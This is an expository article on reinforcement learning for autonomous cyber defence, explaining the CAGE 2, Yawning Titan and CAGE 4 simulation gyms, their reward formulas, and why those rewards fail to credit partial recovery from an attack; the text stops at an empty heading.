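# Reinforcement learning for cyber defence and rewards that miss recovery progress

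## How a defending agent is trained in a simulated network

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to detect and respond to attacks on a computer network with little or no human intervention. Organisations have long relied on rules that human experts write and maintain. Le and Stadler (2025) observe in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* that this work is slow when services and infrastructure change quickly. Much of the research on replacing those rules uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward.

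The defending program, called the blue agent, is trained in a cyber gym, a simulated computer network that it defends against a simulated attacker, the red agent. Designers have to express everything they want from the blue agent through the reward. Recovery from an attack has several stages, including containing the attacker, removing it and restoring services. Most rewards in use give the same value to a network halfway through these stages as to one where recovery has not begun. How much this matters depends on how the agent is trained.

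### States, actions and rewards

A cyber gym runs in discrete steps. The network's state at each step covers the machines on it, the services they run and the attacker's access to each machine. The blue agent receives an observation of the network and picks an action, such as wiping a machine. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the observation as input and gives a probability for each possible action. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an end, which may come after a fixed number of steps or when some condition holds, such as a win for the attacker.

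The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R gives the rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

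Training maximises the expected value of the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

A penalty of 10 that falls ten steps after the next one counts as about 9.0 if the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only about 3.5 if γ is 0.9. A low discount factor therefore gives the agent little reason to start a slow repair, because the benefits arrive late. Le and Stadler set γ to 1 when they define the defender's objective, so every step of the episode counts equally.

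The value function gives the expected return when an agent starts in a given state and follows a particular policy. The action-value function gives the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. Two states with the same immediate reward can differ in value if one leads to a clean network sooner, but an agent can learn this difference only from later rewards.

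### Why the defender sees only part of the network

A real defender never has the full state of the network. Hicks and colleagues point out that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state information, so someone has to reduce the network to a short list of features before any algorithm can use it. Monitoring tools also miss things, and attackers try to stay hidden. The problem is therefore best modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the MDP with a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the state and the action.

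Le and Stadler developed such a model for the gym CAGE 2, described below. For each machine, the model records the attacker's level of access, the services running and the services the attacker has found. There are seven access levels, from "unknown to the attacker" to "services interrupted". The network has on the order of 10³⁹ possible states. The defender receives only one of six values for each machine, and a break-in that the intrusion detection system misses produces the same value as a harmless scan.

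One way to cope is to keep a belief state, a probability for every possible state given everything observed so far. After each action a and observation o the agent updates it by Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts which state the network has probably moved to, and the first factor gives more weight to states that would explain the observation. Many trained agents keep no belief and act only on the latest observation, which can discard a lot of information. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) note that in CAGE 4, a later gym with several cooperating defenders, alerts disappear from the observation once reported, and monitoring produces both false alarms and misses.

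### CAGE 2

CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) is a series of public challenges from a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second challenge, CAGE 2, runs on the CybORG simulator and remains the usual benchmark for a single defending agent. Le and Stadler count more than 35 methods developed for it.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the organisers' description of the network, which supports a factory and has 13 hosts (individual machines) in three subnets. The user subnet holds five hosts of little importance. The enterprise subnet holds three servers and the defender's machine. The operational subnet holds three hosts and the operational server, which keeps the factory running. Firewalls prevent an attacker in the user subnet from reaching the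 operational subnet directly, so the attacker has to go through the enterprise servers.

The observation is a string of 52 bits, four per host. Two of the four bits record the activity seen on the host (none, a scan or an exploit), and the other two record the access that the attacker appears to have (none, user or administrator), according to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022). When Foley and colleagues added a bit for whether the agent's previous action had succeeded, their best average score against one of the attackers improved from −13.5 to −12.2, where 0 is perfect.

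At each step the blue agent chooses one of 145 actions. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), two actions need no target, and the agent can aim each of the other eleven at any of the 13 hosts (2 + 13 × 11 = 145).

| Action | Effect | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Does nothing | 1 |
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for signs of activity | 1 |
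| Analyse | Examines one host in depth | 13 |
| Remove | Evicts an attacker that has only user-level access | 13 |
| Restore | Returns a host to a clean state, whatever access the attacker had | 13 |
| Decoy | Starts one of eight fake services on a host | 104 |

The remove action fails once the attacker has root access, meaning full control of the machine. Restore works even then, but it temporarily interrupts the host's services and carries a penalty in the reward. Decoys delay the attacker. Kiely and colleagues report that the blue agent needs one step to set one up, while the attacker usually needs at least two to find out that the service is fake.

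The red agent starts every episode with root access on one user host, and the defender cannot remove it from that host. To take another machine, it must discover the machines in a subnet, scan one for services, exploit a vulnerable service, and escalate its access to root, in that order. On the operational server it can then take a fifth step, "impact", which disrupts the factory. CAGE 2 includes two attackers that follow these steps by fixed rules. B-line knows the network layout in advance and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without knowing the layout and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third red agent, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) also describes RedSwitch,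 a later addition by Potteiger and colleagues that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps.

This is an invented example of how an episode might begin for one user host. Each move follows the rules of Le and Stadler's model, in which the defender acts first in each step.

| Step | Blue agent | Red agent | True state of the host afterwards | Blue agent's observation of the host |
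|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleeps | Discovers the machines in the user subnet | Known to the attacker | Nothing |
| 2 | Places a decoy on an enterprise server | Scans the host | Scanned | A scan |
| 3 | Places another decoy | Exploits a service, and the alarm stays silent | User-level access | A scan |
| 4 | Analyses the host | Escalates its access | Root access | Root access |
| 5 | Restores the host | Scans a different host | Clean, though the attacker still knows its services | No activity |

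After step 3 the attacker is inside the machine, but the blue agent sees exactly what it would have seen after a second scan. If it had used remove at step 4, without being sure of the intrusion, it would have evicted the attacker before the escalation. It chose to investigate first, and by step 5 only restore can help. If the agent did nothing, the attacker would repeat the same sequence on an enterprise server and then on the operational server.

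Sources differ on whether the attacker (red) or the defender (blue) moves first in each step. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives red before blue as the standard order in CAGE 2. The order matters because an attacker that moves first can take a machine and lose it within the same step, and then neither the observation nor the reward at the end of the step shows the compromise.

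For the competition, Kiely and colleagues ran each entry against each attacker in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for every combination. Most of the strongest entries used a hierarchy, in which a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a policy trained against it. The top three entries earned fairly similar returns with very different defences, so the return alone is a poor guide to how an agent defends. One mainly analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could escalate, while the other two relied heavily on decoys.

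### Yawning Titan

Andrew, Spillard and colleagues introduced a simpler gym, Yawning Titan, from the British government's defence laboratory, in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022). It is deliberately abstract so that researchers can try out algorithms quickly. The network is a graph whose nodes represent machines and whose edges represent connections, with no operating systems, passwords or protocols. Each node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, a marker for whether it is cut off from its neighbours, a record of whether it is compromised, and another of whether the defender has noticed the compromise. An attacker of skill k (above 0 and at most 1) gets an attack score of 100k² / (k + 1 − v) against a node of vulnerability v, and succeeds if the score is at least as high as a random number between 0 and 100. At k = 0.5 and v = 0.5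 the attack works a quarter of the time, and at k = 1 and v = 1 it always works. The defender can scan for intrusions, reduce a node's vulnerability, remove the attacker, reset a node, isolate or reconnect it, and place deceptive nodes.

Users can switch any of this on or off. Bates and colleagues, for example, arranged between 2 and 50 nodes in a line and gave the attacker a fixed entry point and attacks that never fail. The defender could only scan and restore, though a second version added decoys. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, criticises this simplicity because the actions on both sides are unrealistic. Results from Yawning Titan are therefore better evidence about learning algorithms and rewards than about how to run a network.

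### How PPO and DQN improve a policy

A new policy acts more or less at random. PPO and DQN, the two most important algorithms here, both improve it from experience but differ in what the neural network learns to compute.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common choice among CAGE 2 entrants, adjusts the policy directly. It trains the policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the value function. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy. For each action, the algorithm estimates the return that followed and subtracts the return the critic predicted for that situation, which gives the action's advantage. Suppose the critic predicts a return of −12 after a suspicious scan, and the agent analyses the host and gets −9. The advantage is +3, so PPO makes "analyse" more probable in that situation. A negative advantage would make it less probable. The adjustment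 follows the average of ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A(s, a) is that action's advantage.

A good return may be luck, since exploits and alarms succeed or fail at random. PPO therefore clips its updates, which removes any benefit from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, from its value at the start of each round of learning.

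A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the action-value of every available action, and has no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but during training it occasionally chooses at random to try alternatives. After each step, the algorithm computes a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the next situation. If the reward is −1, γ is 0.99 and the best next estimate is −8, the target is −8.92, and the algorithm moves an old estimate of −5 part of the way towards it. The algorithm stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it. Through these targets, a distant reward first affects the estimate for the action just before it, then the estimate for the action before that.

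Either way, the agent needs a lot of practice. Bates and colleagues trained each agent for 0.5 to 2.5 million steps in the Yawning Titan experiments, depending on network size, and for 2.5 million steps (25,000 episodes of 100 steps) in a version of CAGE 2. Because chance affects what an agent learns, they repeated every training run 25 times. The whole project took about 1,478 processor days.

### Learned policies and searching ahead

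A planner is any system that chooses a sequence of defensive actions, and a trained policy is one kind. It does the heavy computation in advance, during training, and can then select an action almost immediately after each observation. Another kind of planner does its computation when it has to act. It uses a model of the network and the attacker to try out possible sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and searches again at the next step.

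Kiely and colleagues received one CAGE 2 entry based on tree search. It scored lowest and was so slow that they could complete only two episodes for each pairing of attacker and episode length. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) did much better with the method in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*. Their method approximates the belief state with a set of sampled guesses about the network, and it uses knowledge of which variables affect which to skip combinations of actions that cannot be optimal. With less than 15 seconds of search, it matched policies that had needed hours of training, and they proved that it approaches the best possible strategy as search time grows.

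That proof concerns the model, which Hammar and colleagues built from CAGE 2's source code, and nobody has the source code of a real attacker. A learned policy also depends on a model, the simulator, but only during training. The two approaches can also be combined. Le and Stadler used PPO to train a policy on a belief state built from sampled guesses, and report that it outperformed the top method on the CAGE 2 leaderboard and took fewer training episodes.

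### Simulators, emulators and live networks

A simulator represents the network as data. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) describes CybORG's simulated systems as objects with no physical copy, whose variables represent their state. A successful exploit is a rule that changes an entry from "scanned" to "user access". An emulator, or emulated cyber range, runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines or hardware, and must translate the agent's choices into real commands. A live network also has real users and attackers, and actions on it have real consequences.

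Reinforcement learning requires the agent to make mistakes, often thousands of them, so most training cannot take place on a production network. Emulated networks are safe but slow. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the emulated mode of NASimEmu, a gym that offers both simulation and emulation, is realistic but takes considerable effort to configure and maintain. Simulators can be extremely fast. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) rewrote CAGE 2 as a lightweight program, MiniCAGE, that ran up to about 950 times faster than the original when it played many episodes in parallel. They checked that the two versions gave matching rewards for six pairings of attacker and defender, but the defenders followed simple scripts, and a trained policy might expose differences that a script would not.

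Several projects try to connect simulators to emulated or physical networks. CybORG pairs its simulator with an emulator that runs on Amazon's cloud, and Foley and colleagues credit the combination with minimising the gap between simulation and reality. But *Automated Cyber Defence* notes that the emulator is closed source, and the developers of Cyberwheel, a newer gym, cited the lack of an emulation environment as one reason for building their own. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, present a system that automatically generates a simulator from an emulated network. A British programme went further and moved an agent from a simulator, PrimAITE, to a range of virtual machines and hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay that this had some success and took significant engineering effort.

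Hicks and colleagues drew on a workshop of 25 specialists for a framework that groups the gaps between simulators and real networks under two headings. The first is the simulated world itself. Attackers follow fixed scripts, ordinary users may be missing or crude, and the program may contain quirks that an agent learns to exploit. In CAGE 2, Emerson and colleagues found misnamed decoys, break-ins that never appeared in the observation, and compromises that triggered the reward only for certain types of exploit. The second is the translation of network defence into states, actions and rewards. Some gyms give the agent information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a reliable list of compromised hosts. Most reset the network after every episode, although a real intruder may wait for months.

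Time is the omission most relevant to recovery. Hicks and colleagues observe that restoring a service or isolating a host in a real network may take seconds, minutes or longer, and that several such jobs can overlap with one another and with the attack. CAGE 4 partly models this with actions that last up to five steps. In CAGE 2, a successful restore takes a host from full attacker control to a clean state in a single step, so a host is never partway through a repair.

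## What the standard rewards count

Most cyber gyms come with a hand-written reward, and researchers usually use it both to train agents and to score them. In CAGE 2, Yawning Titan and CAGE 4, the reward at each step is a sum of penalties for the network's current state and for certain defender actions. Yawning Titan also adds a few bonuses.

### The CAGE 2 reward

Kiely and colleagues give the blue agent's reward at each step of CAGE 2 as

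R = −0.1 (h − 1) − s − b − 10 i

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers, respectively, on which the attacker has root access. The variable b is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server; each is otherwise 0. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always holds the user host on which it starts. Bates and colleagues add that the three operational hosts carry the same penalty as user hosts.

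| Event in a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root access on a user host, other than its starting host | −0.1 per host |
| Attacker has root access on an operational host | −0.1 per host |
| Attacker has root access on an enterprise server | −1 per server |
| Attacker has root access on the operational server | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Defender restores a machine | −1 |

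If the attacker has root access on its starting host, two other user hosts and one enterprise server, and the defender restores another machine, the reward is −0.1 × (3 − 1) − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The best possible reward is 0, which requires that the attacker has root access only on its starting host and that the defender restores nothing.

An attacker with user-level access incurs no penalty for the defender, so evicting it at that stage brings no immediate gain. The benefit comes from avoiding later penalties. Analysing a host, removing an attacker and placing a decoy also carry no penalty. Decoys have no term of their own in the reward, although Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, found that they block up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would directly give the attacker privileged access to a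 host.

The competition score is the sum of these rewards over an episode. Against the B-line attacker, the first entry Kiely and colleagues list averaged about −13.8 over 100 steps. The defender loses 11 points for a single step of disruption, 10 for the disruption and 1 for the root access it requires, so this agent lost little more per episode, on average, than it would have lost from one such step.

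### When restoring a user host pays

A restore costs 1 point, and root access on a user host costs 0.1 points per step. On these two terms alone, restoring a user host costs as much as leaving it compromised for ten steps. If the host would otherwise stay compromised for n more steps, and γ is the discount factor, the gain from restoring it now is

0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) − 1

With γ = 1, the gain is −0.5 when five steps remain, zero when ten remain and +2 when thirty remain. The immediate terms therefore favour neglect when fewer than ten steps remain. The last ten steps make up a third of the shortest competition episodes and a tenth of the longest.

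Discounting makes restoration look worse. At γ = 0.99, the points saved by a restore take eleven steps to outweigh its penalty. At γ = 0.9 they never do, because the bracketed sum stays below 10 however long the episode lasts. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not come back. An attacker that already knows the host's services can exploit one and escalate its access in two moves. If it does, the restore saves at most 0.2 points.

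The 52-bit observation does not include the time step, so an agent that acts on it alone cannot learn to protect user hosts until the last ten steps and then neglect them. The small penalty for a compromised user host therefore affects the agent's behaviour throughout the episode.

This leaves out the attacker's onward movement. According to the CybORG++ documentation, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the attacker moves from user hosts 1 and 2 to Enterprise 1, and from user hosts 3 and 4 to Enterprise 0. Either one leads to Enterprise 2, which has direct access to the operational server.

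In an invented example, the attacker has root access on user host 1 and knows which machines lie ahead. It needs three moves (scan, exploit, escalate) to take each one. Every move succeeds, and the defender does not interfere.

| Step | Attacker's progress | Penalty per step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Holds the user host | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3–5 | Also holds Enterprise 1 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 6–8 | Also holds Enterprise 2 | 2.1 | 9.8 |
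| 9 | Also holds the operational server | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 10 | Disrupts the operational server | 13.1 | 26.0 |

Neglect over ten steps loses 26 points instead of 1. With two steps left in the episode, neglect still loses fewer points than a restore (0.2 against 1). With three left, neglect loses 1.3, so the break-even point falls from ten steps to about three.

These figures exaggerate the value of a single restore, because it only delays an attacker that keeps its starting host. The defender could also ignore the user host and restore Enterprise 1 whenever the attacker compromises it. Either way, the defender receives −1 when it restores a host and has to learn the benefit from later rewards.

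### Four sources of bias

In an appendix, Bates and colleagues list four features of the CAGE 2 reward that may push agents towards poor policies.

1. All user hosts carry the same penalty, although they differ in how vulnerable they are and therefore in what their loss leads to. The same is true within the enterprise subnet. Losing Enterprise 2 costs no more than losing Enterprise 0, even though only Enterprise 2 has direct access to the operational server.
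2. Root access costs 1 point per step on an enterprise server and on the operational server alike. From the operational server, the attacker is one move away from causing a loss of 10 points. In the example above, it was seven moves away when it took Enterprise 1.
3. An operational host costs 0.1 points per step, like a user host, although an attacker there has fewer steps left to the operational server. Bates and colleagues expect a defender trained on this reward to generalise badly to an attacker that used this route.
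4. The charge for a restore equals the cost of one step of root access on a server, or ten steps on a user host. This favours restoring servers and leaving user hosts alone. But the attacker has to pass through a user host to reach the operational server, so the charge can work against the 10-point penalty for disruption.

As evidence for the last point, Bates and colleagues report that trained agents restored enterprise hosts far more often than user hosts. They did not change the four features one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

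The equal penalties may matter less than they seem to. An agent with accurate value estimates would still protect Enterprise 2 more carefully than Enterprise 0, though it would take longer to learn to do so. The penalty for restoring is harder to justify. More training cannot correct a penalty of the wrong size, because the penalty is part of the reward the agent learns to maximise.

### The Yawning Titan reward

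Yawning Titan's reward has more terms for actions. Bates and colleagues took the main ones from its public code and note that the full function has further terms and exceptions. Their experiments used a simplified version, which they call complex dense negative (CDN). "Dense" means the reward is non-zero at most steps.

| Term | Yawning Titan | CDN |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the network | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability | −0.5 | not used |
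| Make a node safe | −0.5 | not used |
| Restore a node | −1 | −0.5 |
| Isolate a node | −10 | not used |
| Reconnect a node | 0 | not used |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 | not used |
| Place a decoy | not used | −0.25 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Compromised nodes | −1 per node, if more than 30% of the network is compromised | −1 per node |
| Reduction in vulnerability | +4 × the reduction | not used |

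Under the 30 per cent threshold, the defender can score higher by leaving a recovery unfinished. In a network of ten nodes with four compromised, it loses 4 points per step. Restoring one node loses it 1 point but reduces that penalty to zero. Restoring the other three would lose it 3 more points without changing the penalty, while doing nothing for three steps would gain it 1.5. On the listed terms, the defender does better to stop after restoring one of the four nodes, unless it expects the attacker to spread again. In a network of 50 nodes, 15 can stay compromised without any penalty.

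In Yawning Titan, the penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring it, even though isolation is an obvious way to stop an intrusion from spreading. The gym applies this penalty to every node, not just to servers on which a business depends, where it might be suitable. Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and find no clear justification for their sizes. Penalties also differ greatly between gyms. A decoy carries no penalty in CAGE 2, whereas a deceptive node carries a penalty of 8 points in Yawning Titan.

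### CAGE 4

The fourth CAGE challenge has several defenders, each responsible for part of a network. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a test of methods that train several agents together. TTCP, the five-country partnership that runs the series, gives the details of the scenario in its documentation for *CAGE Challenge 4*.

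The network supports a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Two deployed networks, A and B, each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. A headquarters network has three zones, and a contractor network controls the drones. Each of the four deployed zones has its own blue agent to defend it, a fifth agent defends the headquarters, and the contractor network is undefended. Each zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user hosts, with the numbers drawn at random.

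The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor network and always keeps a foothold there. It can gain access to other machines when a simulated user opens a phishing email or accesses a compromised service. Every host has these users, called green agents. They work locally or try to reach services elsewhere, and they sometimes set off false alarms.

An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. In phase 1 all missions have low priority. In phase 2A the mission in deployed network A has high priority, and in phase 2B the mission in deployed network B does. The rules about which zones may communicate also change between phases. In phase 2A, for instance, the operational zone of network A disconnects from every other network.

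The penalties depend on zone and phase. Each cell below lists, in order, the points the blue team loses when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a host or a user accesses a compromised service.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
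| Restricted zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

This scheme penalises disruption more precisely than CAGE 2 does. Restoring a host takes five steps, during which its user cannot work. In operational zone A, the defender can lose up to 5 points per restore in phase 1 and up to 50 in phase 2A, if the user tries to work at every step. The defender therefore has a reason to finish its repairs before the mission starts.

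In CAGE 2, the defender loses a point at every step that the attacker has root access on a server. CAGE 4's documented penalties include none for the attacker's presence alone, so an attacker can have root access on a host without lowering the defender's score until it interferes with something or a user encounters it. The same defender can therefore get very different scores against different attackers. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) built an attacker that gains root access faster than the standard one, returns to the hosts it already holds and spends more of its time disrupting them. KEEP, one of the two trained defenders with public code, averaged −187 against the standard attacker and −1,116 against theirs.

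Rice and colleagues also found that each restore deducts 1 point from the team's score, a penalty that the documentation's reward tables do not list. This penalty made up 41.4 per cent of the points KEEP lost, which corresponds to nearly 80 restores per episode. The other public defender, H-MARL Expert, scored 50.9 points better than KEEP, and 40.3 of those points came from restoring machines less often.

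The simulator deducts the point for every restore order, even one it discards because the defender's previous action is still running. Both public defenders check whether an action is still running. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points per episode, although the actions carried out on the network were the same at every step. They also wrote a rule-based defender that recovered more than KEEP did. It scored 333 points less than KEEP when it sent orders without waiting for its agents to be free, almost entirely because of the penalty.

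### What the sums leave out

After a real intrusion, the defenders have to close the route the attacker used, keep evidence of what it did, and change any passwords or keys it may have stolen. None of the three rewards measures whether they have done so.

Yawning Titan comes closest to rewarding recovery progress, with its bonus for reducing vulnerability. An action that reduces a node's vulnerability by 0.2 receives a 0.5-point penalty and a 0.8-point bonus. But the bonus is the same whether or not the attacker used the node, so it does not show whether the entry route is closed. In CAGE 4, the defenders can block traffic between zones, which may keep the attacker out, but the only reward term that directly reflects a block is the penalty for any legitimate connection it cuts off.

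None of the three rewards has a term for evidence or credentials. Defenders in the gyms also cannot change a password or copy a disk before wiping it, so adding a bonus for these actions would achieve nothing unless someone also added them to the simulator.

Suppose the CAGE 2 formula scored two real teams, each with an attacker in control of one enterprise server. One team has cut the attacker's connection, copied the disk and changed the stolen passwords, but the attacker's software is still running with root access. The other has not started responding. Both lose 1 point per step. If both then restore their servers, the penalty drops to 0 for each, although the attacker can get back into the second team's server with the old password.

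CAGE 4 has repairs that take time, but its reward does not depend on how far they have progressed. The team receives the same penalty whether a user cannot work because a restore has just begun, because it is in its fourth step, or because the attacker has degraded the host.

### The designers' case

Frequent feedback gives an untrained agent something to learn from. In the ten-step example above, a penalty for disruption alone would have arrived at step 10, without showing which earlier decision caused it. Under the CAGE 2 reward, the penalty rises as soon as the attacker takes Enterprise 1, at step 3. Bates and colleagues criticise such rewards but accept that they make exploration easier and can produce apparently effective agents in fewer training steps.

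The designers also need to penalise disruption. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), which reuses the CAGE 2 penalties, explains the penalty for restoring as a stand-in for the harm that downtime does to a working system. If the reward counted only security, a defender could score well by making the network useless. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, give the example of a policy that earns a high reward by locking every account. TTCP accordingly gives the defenders in CAGE 4 the main task of maintaining operations while preventing malicious activity.

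The case for penalising repairs is strong, but CAGE 2 does so crudely, deducting 1 point whether the repaired machine is an unimportant user host or the server that runs the factory. CAGE 4 improves on this by making most of the penalty depend on whose work the repair interrupts.

Competitions also need a common score. Kiely and colleagues wanted to address the lack of a systematic public comparison between types of defender, and a single reward let them rank sixteen very different entries. Published rewards help other researchers reproduce results, but McFadden and colleagues found that 10 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not fully specify the reward function.

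Scores calculated with the same formula may still not be comparable. Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare CAGE 4 defenders or attackers, and none included all the details needed to make the scores comparable. Scores also vary by chance because the official evaluation does not fix the random choices that a policy makes. For KEEP, a mean score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard.

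## What recovery from an attack consists of

Recovery from a cyberattack means returning a network to a secure and working condition, whereas prevention means stopping an attack from succeeding. Papers differ on whether recovery includes response. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) treats the two as separate stages. During response, defenders trace the attacker's footprint and reconfigure the network to limit further damage. During recovery, they restore performance, often while the response is still going on. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, NDSS 2026) defines recovery more broadly, as lasting from the first response action until the network is both secure and operational. The broader definition is more useful for judging a reward, because a defending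 agent has to do all of this work.

The "restore" action in a simulator covers much less than real recovery. It cleans one host but doesn't show how the attacker got in or close that route. Real organisations take an average of 73 days to respond to and recover from an incident, according to an IBM report that Hammar and colleagues cite.

### How practitioners divide the work

Much of the standard guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, sets out NIST's current advice on incident response. NIST finalised it in April 2025.

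Larson (2025), in *NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3*, lists the four phases of the previous revision's cycle: preparation, detection and analysis, containment with eradication and recovery, and post-incident work. Revision 3 instead follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response*, a podcast summary, assigns the first three to preparation and the last three to dealing with an incident. NIST considers all six vital to incident response, so an organisation should plan its recovery before an attack.

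NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, Special Publication 800-184, separates tactical recovery, which follows a playbook written before the attack, from strategic recovery, which uses the lessons of the attack to improve later plans. A draft of the guide includes a worked example of a data breach that divides the tactical phase into initiation, execution and termination. NIST notes that recovery usually involves more than restoring data from a backup, and that a system may come back online in stages.

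NIST wrote this guidance for organisations, which can interpret a word like "termination" for themselves, but a training program needs a definition it can compute.

### The six-part recovery state

Hammar and colleagues describe progress with a recovery state, a list of six numbers. Each number gives the progress of one stage, from 0 for no progress to 1 for completion. They based the stages on D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques from the American research organisation MITRE.

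| Component | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Containment | The defenders have isolated the attack and it cannot spread |
| Assessment | They know its scope and severity |
| Preservation | They have secured the forensic evidence |
| Eviction | They have revoked the attacker's access and removed any malicious code or processes |
| Hardening | They have changed the system to prevent the same attack from recurring |
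| Restoration | Services are running and users have access again |

The state starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and recovery is complete at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The definition does not fix an order, but the instructions for the language model that proposes actions give the order in the table as the ideal one.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) made each component a yes-or-no flag in a preprint with the same title. The later version can also record partial progress, such as a traffic block that isolates only some of the attack. However, it gives no rule for calculating the fractions, and its published instructions to the language model still ask for an action that changes a property from "false" to "true".

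### Recovery time

The recovery time T is the total time that the defenders' actions take until all six components first equal 1:

T = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_τ₋₁, a_τ₋₁)

Here c(s, a) is the time that action a takes in recovery state s, and τ is the number of actions needed. Hammar and colleagues give an example with four actions. Assessment and containment together take 1 minute, copying disks for evidence takes 120, eviction and hardening take 25, and restoration takes 5. The recovery time is 1 + 120 + 25 + 5 = 151 minutes.

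Almost four-fifths of that time is spent on evidence. If the defenders copied the disks before containing the attack and the durations stayed the same, T would still be 151 minutes, but the attack could spread for two hours instead of one minute. Recovery time alone therefore does not measure the damage during recovery. The durations can depend on the state, so a model could make later actions slower after the attack has spread. Hammar and colleagues also allow the sum to include extra costs, such as service unavailability.

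Stages can also overlap. If one team isolates hosts for two hours while another analyses logs for three, the two tasks together take three hours instead of five. Hammar and colleagues apply this to WannaCry, the ransomware that hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017. Containment took about 8 hours, patching about 5 days and full restoration of services roughly a week. Different organisations worked on these in parallel and so cut the recovery time from about two weeks to one.

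In their experiments, Hammar and colleagues count each action as one unit of time, or two if it includes superfluous steps, instead of estimating how long it would take. A recovery time of 6 therefore means six efficient actions, whether they would take an hour or a month.

### A ransomware attack in six actions

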